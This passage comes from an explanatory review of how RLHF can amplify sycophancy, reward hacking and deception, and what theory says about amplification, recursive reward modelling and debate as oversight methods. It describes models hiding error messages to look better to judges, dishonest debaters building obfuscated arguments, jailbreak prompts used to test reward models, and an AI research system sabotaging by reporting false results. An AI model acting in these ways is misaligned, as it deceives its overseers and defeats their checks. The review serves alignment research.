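| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.4 means that raters choose the agreeing answer only 60% of the time. Strong optimisation can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into something the model does almost every time, whether the preference is good or bad.

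Repeating the cycle doesn't help if the raters keep the same bias. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers wrongly, but here the reward model already matches the raters' preferences. A second round at β = 2, starting from the model that agrees 49% of the time, raises agreement to 68%.

Real answers don't all earn one of two rewards, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be any measurable property of an answer, such as whether it agrees with the user. Then

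$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when g and the weight tend to be high together, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have larger weights on average than the rest. For a yes-or-no property, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' average weights, where p is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. In the example at β = 2, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.23 − 1)/1.37 ≈ 0.19, which is the rise from 30% to 49%.

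A model that almost never agrees with false beliefs changes less because of the factor p(1 − p). Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune. But that depends on how hard the developer optimises. With the same reward gap, a model that starts out agreeing with false beliefs 1% of the time reaches 7% at β = 5 and 36% at β = 10.

When β is small, the weight is close to 1 + βr, so the condition for sycophancy to rise is simply that agreeing answers get more reward on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections score far higher on average, and at β = 0.5 agreement falls from 30% to 22%. At β = 2 it rises to 93%, because the model now mostly gives the rare agreeing answers that score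 5. A developer who sees sycophancy fall under weak optimisation therefore can't assume that it will keep falling as optimisation gets stronger.

The same reasoning applies to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

### From the raters' bias to the reward

In RLHF, the obvious source of the reward gap is the raters' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, this average equals the gap in mean reward, so when raters tend to favour agreement, the agreeing answers get a higher mean reward.

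Raters can choose agreeing answers most of the time even when those answers score lower on average. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers score 1 point above the corrections, and the tenth, which is grossly wrong, scores 10 points below. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in about 66% of pairs, but agreeing answers score 0.1 points lower on average. If people's choices do not fit the formula, the result holds only when the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors.

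Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, user feedback such as a thumbs-up should make models more sycophantic than annotator feedback does. That would fit OpenAI's account of a 2025 update to GPT-4o that put too much weight on short-term reactions.

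The researchers tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took questions with known answers and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or, after a first answer, a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. The accurate answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on about 30% to 40%.

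They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour, but weaker evidence about how common the problem is. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have responded partly to tone or length. The reward models were also small, at most about 7 billion parameters. One of the sample prompts is a question about the model's favourite colour, with blue as the suggested answer, which is not a misconception. The experiment did not measure the raters' bias, so it does not test the step from raters to reward.

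The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern in them, and perfect optimisation, none of which real training has. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, interprets the result to mean that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues also describe sycophancy as tending to grow with model size, but the survey finds that this varies between settings.

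### Penalising agreement

The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given prompt:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here m₁ is the average weight of the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of its corrections. In the example with a gap of 0.4, λ is 0.4 at every β, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. The deduction prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove existing sycophancy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the result is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. This closeness is meant to preserve the other benefits of the training.

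Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest using one value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They haven't trained a model this way. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The method needs an automatic detector of agreement, but agreement is often implicit in what an answer leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer must also know which beliefs are false. This is easy for trivia questions, but on hard-to-check tasks the developer wanted the human feedback to establish exactly that.

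### Judges who see only part of the work

In the sycophancy example, raters could see the whole answer and preferred the wrong one. Raters with sound preferences can also reward bad work because they can't see all of it, like those who thought a robotic hand had grasped an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, which becomes more common as models run commands and browse the web without users following every step.

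Suppose a software assistant installs programs and can hide error messages, and a human judge sees only the log. The judge values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a failure with a hidden error at −6. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid an error. A judge who thinks these equally likely values this log at −3. Hiding the error therefore scores higher than showing it, though the judge would consider it worse if they knew. Showing the error scores higher only if the judge thinks the chance of a hidden error is more than five in six.

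Lang and colleagues compare how good a policy really is, J, with how good it looks to the judge, $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two differ by the judge's average overestimate, E⁺, minus the average underestimate, E⁻:

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy is not the best one, it looks better than the best policy but is worse. By the equation, it must then produce a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best policy does. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation", which includes hiding errors. They call the second "overjustification", in which the model gives up some real value to show that it did well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

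This theorem gives mathematical support to the stronger of Wentworth's claims, that training can turn visible failures into hidden ones. The model need not intend to deceive, because hiding errors scores better. But the theorem applies only where the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, and it doesn't establish how often they differ. It also assumes that each outcome always produces the same log, that training fully optimises the reward, and that a single judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula without learning what the model tends to do. A perfectly rational judge who knew the policy and how its environment worked would give correct feedback even without seeing the result.

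One remedy is to model what the judge believes and correct for it, but in the installation example this can fail even with perfect knowledge of those beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off, so we can infer from the judge's choices only an average of how much they value the two cases. No amount of further feedback of the same kind would let us work out the two values separately.

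Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of their toy examples with a simulated judge. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while the corrected method chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that if the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the model of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. A later theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), relaxes the requirement further, so that a developer would need only a model flexible enough to represent everything the true beliefs would allow, not an exact description of them.

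### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Perhaps a developer could avoid these problems by finding a reward that is imperfect but safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a substitute reward "unhackable" if a policy that scores higher than another on the substitute never scores lower on the true reward. An unhackable substitute may still give equal scores to policies that differ on the true reward.

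They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward is unhackable, because any plan that scores more on it cleans at least as many rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean.

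The first reward also fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The first policy scores 1 and the second 0.9, even though the second cleans an average of 1.9 rooms a day and the first cleans only 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it rates them all the same and so gives the robot nothing to learn from. The result still holds if the developer considers only policies that score almost as high as possible. If the list of policies is finite, however, some useful unhackable substitute always exists.

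Language models sample their answers at random, so a learned reward with any error that changes the ranking is hackable in this sense. This is less damaging to RLHF than it sounds, because the definition is so strict that it can't distinguish a good reward model from a poor one. It applies equally to hand-written rewards and AI judges. It also counts policies that training may never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a substitute reward for dishwashing would fail their test if a robot could score badly at washing dishes but solve climate change instead, even though no robot would come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

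They advise developers to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then check the policy by other means before releasing it. They also describe cases where the true reward rises at first and then collapses while the substitute keeps rising. Experiments on language models have since measured this pattern in detail.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers care about. It assumes that the substitute reward and the true reward are correlated on the behaviour of a starting policy, and it counts training as reward hacking only if the resulting policy scores lower on the true reward than the starting policy did. Under this definition, a flawed reward can still improve the policy if the developer stops training early enough.

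### When raters disagree

The analysis so far assumes one true reward. But raters often want different things, and a reward model without data on who made each choice has to combine their preferences somehow. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, what instructions they followed and what mood they were in.

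They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all of them. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A:

- A beats B in 60% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, so it averages 60%.
- B beats A in 40% and beats C in 100%, so it averages 70%.
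- C beats A in 40% and never beats B, so it averages 20%.

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Without C in the data, A gets the highest score. The answer the model learns to give can therefore depend on which answers the developer happens to include.

The 60 raters can also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average then falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, which leaves A first with 60%. Someone could use this tactic to influence a model, though they would need to know roughly how others were voting.

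The count also leaves out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of them from high-income families. The majority would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Low-income students then miss information that could determine whether they can afford college. If users had instead rated how much each answer was worth to them on a common scale, and the company had trained the chatbot on the average ratings, it would have learned to mention the grants. However, a few people with extreme preferences can determine the result when ratings are averaged.

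When disagreement comes from hidden context that adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value, as it should. In general, though, comparisons alone don't contain enough information to recover those averages, so a better algorithm can't fix the problem without different data.

These proofs assume unlimited comparisons between answers drawn evenly from a fixed list. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, points out that elections have a few separate candidates, whereas a language model can give an enormous number of related answers and changes as developers collect data. The voting analogy also leaves out that a reward model learns from similarities between answers.

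Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one practical consequence on data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the combined data don't record which instruction applied. The researchers trained reward models on the data, then gave them pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

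| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, and the researchers used a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that some raters would like and others would find harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. Without this cautious scoring, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, which was worse than the ordinary model. The researchers tested only how the reward models chose between pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot with those models.

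Other ways of combining preferences may have better guarantees than RLHF. One is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction a policy could give users to the average satisfaction the method achieves, so a higher ratio is worse. Without a penalty for drift, the ratio for RLHF is at least about twice that for Nash learning. With the penalty, RLHF's ratio can be unlimited, depending on which pairs of answers people compare, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds. These worst cases may be rare in practice, and both methods depend on people knowing which answer is better for them.

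## The designs meant to extend human judgement, and what is proved about them

Better ways of combining people's preferences do not help when people cannot tell which answer is better. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three designs to help them judge: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. Each design substitutes smaller judgements that a person can make for one that is too hard. Most of the proofs concern debate, and they hold only under strong assumptions about the debaters, the arguments and the judge.

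### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the answers that the whole team gave. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the cycle:

1. The person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
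2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The person asks a fixed number of these, then answers the original question.
3. The model trains to produce the team's answer by itself.
4. The person works with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model answers at random, so the team does no better than the person alone. Once the model has learned the answers a person can give unaided, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers next. If people were arranged in a tree and each passed three subquestions to others, the tenth level below the top would have 59,049 people. The model is meant to approximate the answer such a tree would give, without anyone having to assemble it. To save human time, a second model learns to choose subquestions and combine answers as the person does, and it produces the training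 data.

For example, someone might have to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model could estimate what each design would cost, how often it would break down and which groups of passengers it would serve badly. The person would then decide how much each of these matters. Nobody has a formula for a good transport system, so the model has to learn what counts as good from how people combine these estimates.

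The design assumes that a person with several copies of a model can do better than one copy. The team doesn't have to be efficient. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the team's work. But some problems may depend on an insight that nobody can divide into parts, and then the extra copies add little.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles, with a fixed algorithm in place of the person. One puzzle asks where an item ends up when 64 items are shuffled in the same way many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the algorithm splits the question into where the item is after 16 shuffles and where an item in that position goes after 16 more. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions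 of examples. This is evidence that the training process can work, but the algorithm always split the questions correctly, so the experiment did not test how well people would split them.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model from time to time during training, as a safeguard.

### Recursive reward modelling

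Recursive reward modelling uses AI assistance to judge work instead of to produce it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of assistants in which each helps people judge the work of the next, as Leike also explains in his talk. Each new model trains on a learned reward instead of imitating the team of people and assistants, so it can find solutions that the team can recognise but could not have produced.

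Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write fantasy novels. Someone would have to read each whole novel before giving feedback, which would be very slow. AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the developer can train the assistants with ordinary human feedback. The person then judges the novel with the help of the assistants' reports.

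For this to work, four things must hold at every level:

- The reward model must learn what people want accurately enough.
- Judging the work must be easier than producing it, and each assistant's job must be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge.
- The assistants' reports must together cover everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the model may learn to copy other novels.
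- Errors must not build up from one level to the next.

The second condition can fail for yes-or-no questions, because judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues reply that the condition holds again if the model must also explain its answer. They suggest meeting the third condition by having one model propose how to divide up the judging while another looks for gaps in the proposal, but the second model can have gaps in its own knowledge.

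Leike and colleagues call the fourth condition an important open question. If each level spoils 2% of the judgements that would otherwise have been right, and nothing later corrects them, 98% are right after one level, 96% after two, about 82% after ten ($0.98^{10}$) and only 36% after fifty. But if each level corrects half of the errors it inherits and adds new errors in 2% of judgements, the error rate never rises above 4%. Whether the method scales therefore depends less on how often assistants make mistakes than on whether the next level catches them. They suggest using several assistants together, or training assistants to search for one another's mistakes.

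Amplification has the same problem, and its errors can grow faster because an answer may depend on several smaller answers. If an answer depends on two others, each independently right 98% of the time, both are right only 96% of the time. In the shuffling puzzle, accuracy fell slightly with each added level.

### The rules of debate

Debate gives the job of finding errors to an opponent with a reason to look for them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose these rules:

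1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
5. Whatever one gains the other loses, so neither benefits from helping the other to mislead the judge.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear every argument about Alaska and Bali, because each debater makes only the reply most likely to win. After training, developers can use the first answer without a debate.

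The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can establish whether this is true for a given kind of question and judge. Their paper reports one small test, with an image classifier as the judge.

### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

The way debate could work is easiest to see when a large claim is made up of small ones. Suppose a judge wants the total of 1,000 numbers but has time for only a few additions. The true total is 50,000, but Alice claims that it is 50,300. Bob disagrees, so Alice must state the totals of the first 500 numbers and the last 500. The judge checks that these add up to 50,300. If they do, at least one of the two totals must be wrong, and Bob names one that is. Alice must then split that half in the same way.

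| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,000 | 50,300 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 501 to 1,000 | 25,500 | 25,200 |
| 2 | 501 to 750 | 13,000 | 12,700 |
| 3 | 501 to 625 | 6,600 | 6,300 |
| 9 | 612 to 613 | 410 | 110 |
| 10 | 612 | 347 | 47 |

After ten rounds, Alice claims that the 612th number is 347. The judge looks it up, finds 47 and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions instead of 999. A million numbers would take only twenty rounds. If Alice had told the truth, the judge would have found the number she claimed whichever part Bob challenged, so her best strategy is to be honest.

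Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers, and it also explains their main theorem. A judge works in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect debate gives the right answer.

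Suppose a computation takes $2^{100}$ steps, far too many for anyone to follow, but uses little enough memory that Alice can write down its contents at any step. She states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If her final result is false, she must be wrong about the first half of the computation or the second. Bob says which, and Alice states what the memory contains halfway through that part. A hundred rounds of this reduce the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

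*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge doesn't have to read the whole exchange. For any problem that debate can decide in this way, the number of places the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places.

In theory, amplification can also solve the problems in PSPACE, but debate may solve them in fewer steps. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so the judge compares only one pair.

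These results assume that both debaters can find the best move, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy and list many ways in which debate might fail with real people. A judge may refuse to give up a false belief, or may have to weigh many weak pieces of evidence when no single fact settles the question. Training could also cycle, because if both debaters become honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and one of them can then start lying again and win for a while.

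### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could win the dispute about the 1,000 numbers because he could add them up himself and see which half was wrong. In many disputes he would know that Alice's conclusion was false but not where her argument failed. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). They had tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and changed the rules to stop several other dishonest tactics, but they had no remedy for this one.

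They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody has published what those primes are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. An opponent who could tell which one for any X could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range, but nobody knows how to do that in a practical amount of time, so the opponent can only say that there must be an error somewhere.

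A dishonest debater can make the same objection to an honest argument. Suppose two arguments have 1,000 steps each, and one contains a single false step that neither debater can locate. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the false step is 2%. Otherwise, both arguments pass every check. If the judge accepts long arguments that pass, the judge will usually accept the false one. Rejecting all long arguments would avoid this mistake, but it would also mean rejecting the true one.

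Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worry more about their physics examples, because the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. They also describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. If a false answer rests on ten such independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. Both debaters can then be nearly certain that the argument contains an error, even though each claim on its own is about as likely to be true as false.

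This makes debate much less powerful than the theory suggests. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. In practice, these are conclusions supported by arguments short enough to write out in full. Experts often know things they cannot justify in this way. A physicist may be rightly confident after solving hundreds of similar problems but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano think amplification may have the same limitation, since it also relies on dividing questions into parts.

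### Writing out every step

One reply is to accept the limit and make debate work well within it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it all and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw from Bob, because he can go through 1,000 written steps one by one.

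The honest debater provably needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays constant, however long the argument is. For example, if a model drafts a contract, a rater could give useful feedback on the whole document after reading only a few sentences, whether it has ten pages or a thousand. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict how people would judge the other steps. If they predict badly, the debater checking the argument may overlook a step that a person would have rejected.

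Two debaters may not be necessary. Some famous theorems show how a weak judge can check a single powerful system, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that they fail when the computation depends on human judgements that nobody can express as a formula, which was a reason to use competing systems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods of this kind for a single system.

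Having to write everything out makes very long arguments impractical. To defend a large program this way, a model would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. In ordinary debate, the debaters could go straight to the one disputed function, so researchers still want a version that doesn't need the full argument.

### Estimating instead of refuting

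*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the repeated narrowing to smaller claims but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

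With this change, a flaw that nobody can find hurts Alice instead of Bob. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of Alice's claims a 50% chance of being true. To win, Alice would have to show that one of these figures is wrong, and she doesn't know where the factors are either. The researchers prove that Bob can always choose probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she has, so a dishonest prover loses on average.

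But Bob can also attack a sound argument by doubting every part of it slightly. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 claims, all true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all 100 and the claims are independent, it has only a 37% chance of being right. If any 60 are enough, the conclusion is still at least 97% likely, even if the claims tend to fail together. The second argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The researchers prove that an honest prover wins with a stable argument, provided the debaters can resolve the smaller claims.

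Without stability, the method rejects true conclusions along with false ones. This is the safer way to fail, because a dishonest prover still cannot win, but it limits what the method can be used for. A programmer can make the case for a program more stable by adding many overlapping tests, but it may be impossible to do the same for a long proof in which one wrong step ruins the result. Nobody has shown how many important questions have a stable argument for the right answer. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint; the error came from how the preprint defined stability.

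### Whether debaters can learn to win

All these theorems describe what a good debater could do, but not whether training would produce one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the neglected question about training is the more important one. They also object to picturing a superhuman AI system as one that can solve the hardest cases of very hard problems, arguing that no physical computer is likely to do that. In their view, an AI system that seems to do so has probably learned something about the cases that actually arise, so its main advantage over people will be what it has learned about the world.

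In their model, a judge rules on a long series of questions. The debaters don't know the judge's standards in advance and have to learn them from the verdicts, and nobody tells them the right answers. The researchers count how often Alice's proposed answer is wrong.

In one example, the same question comes up in every round, with two possible answers and two possible arguments. With the first argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies, and with the second, the judge accepts whatever Bob says. Alice begins with a random choice and changes it only when she loses, so she has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob contradicts her, she loses and changes her choice, and on average she makes at most 1.5 mistakes. If Bob agrees with her, she wins every round with the wrong answer, so she never learns the right one.

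Bob has a reason to contradict Alice in any single round, but the usual theoretical objective measures only his worst case. In that case Alice always has an unanswerable argument, so all of Bob's strategies score the same. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses he could have avoided, which rewards him for contradicting her. A debater trained to win as many rounds as possible would probably learn to contradict its opponent anyway, so the example is a stronger objection to the existing theory than to debate in practice.

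They also construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, even with the improved objective, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. They suggest that developers explore cooperation. However, their cooperating debaters both aim to find the right answer, and developers use debate because they cannot assume that models have this aim. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but feared that the two would agree on a consistent set of lies.

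Their most worrying result for human feedback concerns judges who make mistakes. If the best debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then with a judge who gets k rounds wrong, some problems force them into a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, a few wrong labels add far fewer mistakes, roughly in proportion to the number of wrong labels. So a debate can make the judge's task easier and still be very sensitive to the errors that remain. But these are worst-case results on problems that the researchers built for the purpose, so they are open to some of the same criticism that Lechner and colleagues make of earlier work.

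### What a case for safety would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues set out what such an argument would look like for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the system through debate to be honest. The argument makes four assumptions:

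- The system has become good at debate. Training must have tried enough strategies to find the winning ones, including any that the system might avoid trying.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest. This is where the argument depends on the theorems, and on judges who make few errors.
- The system will not become much less honest once people start using it. The company would keep training it during use to prevent this.
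- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues call their argument "not strong with current techniques" and offer it mainly as a guide to what researchers should work on. It became the basis for the alignment part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, saying that they take their name from fields such as safety engineering but don't adequately cover what harm could occur over a system's whole life and how to reduce it.

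The fourth assumption limits where the argument could apply. Even the better theorems prove only that dishonesty loses on average. If 99.9% of a system's 10,000 answers are honest, ten are dishonest. A company could probably catch or survive ten false research results, especially if it repeats important experiments. It could not accept the same rate where a single dishonest answer might cause an irreversible disaster.

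## Training experiments with human preferences

The theorems about rewards and debate mostly assume perfect training. Researchers have tested what happens in practice by training models on preferences and measuring the results. People gave the feedback in the best-known early experiments. In many later ones, a model gave it instead, because precise measurements require more human judgements than most researchers can afford.

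### What people's comparisons achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested their method in 2017 on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true score, which the researchers hid from the system during training and used afterwards to measure how well it had learned. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did almost as well as robots trained directly on the true score. With 5,500 comparisons, the Atari players did worse than those trained on the true score in most games, but better in the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, which the game's score did not count.

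The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the start instead of throughout training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. This happened because the reward model had not been trained on the kind of play that the system later developed. Raters' mistakes weren't the cause, because the comparisons in this test came from the true score.

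In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters chose the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters over human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Over-optimisation also occurred when people judged the results. When the researchers trained versions with weaker and weaker penalties for drift, raters liked the summaries better at first, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

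InstructGPT extended the method to a wide range of instructions. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required using only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

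However, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, whose answers contractors preferred to those of the much larger GPT-3, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When the prompt asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When users asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's, because its training had taught it to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

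### Fresh feedback from people

Bai and colleagues ran the most direct test of iteration with human raters. They first checked how long a reward model stays reliable by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then used one to train a policy and the other to score it. The two models' scores were roughly similar until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. This check can't detect a bias that all the raters share, because both reward models would have learned it.

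The weekly updates were meant to correct this, and raters preferred the updated models, but those models had also been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. So the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each, with identical settings. One model's data came only from early models. The other's came in equal thirds from early models, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

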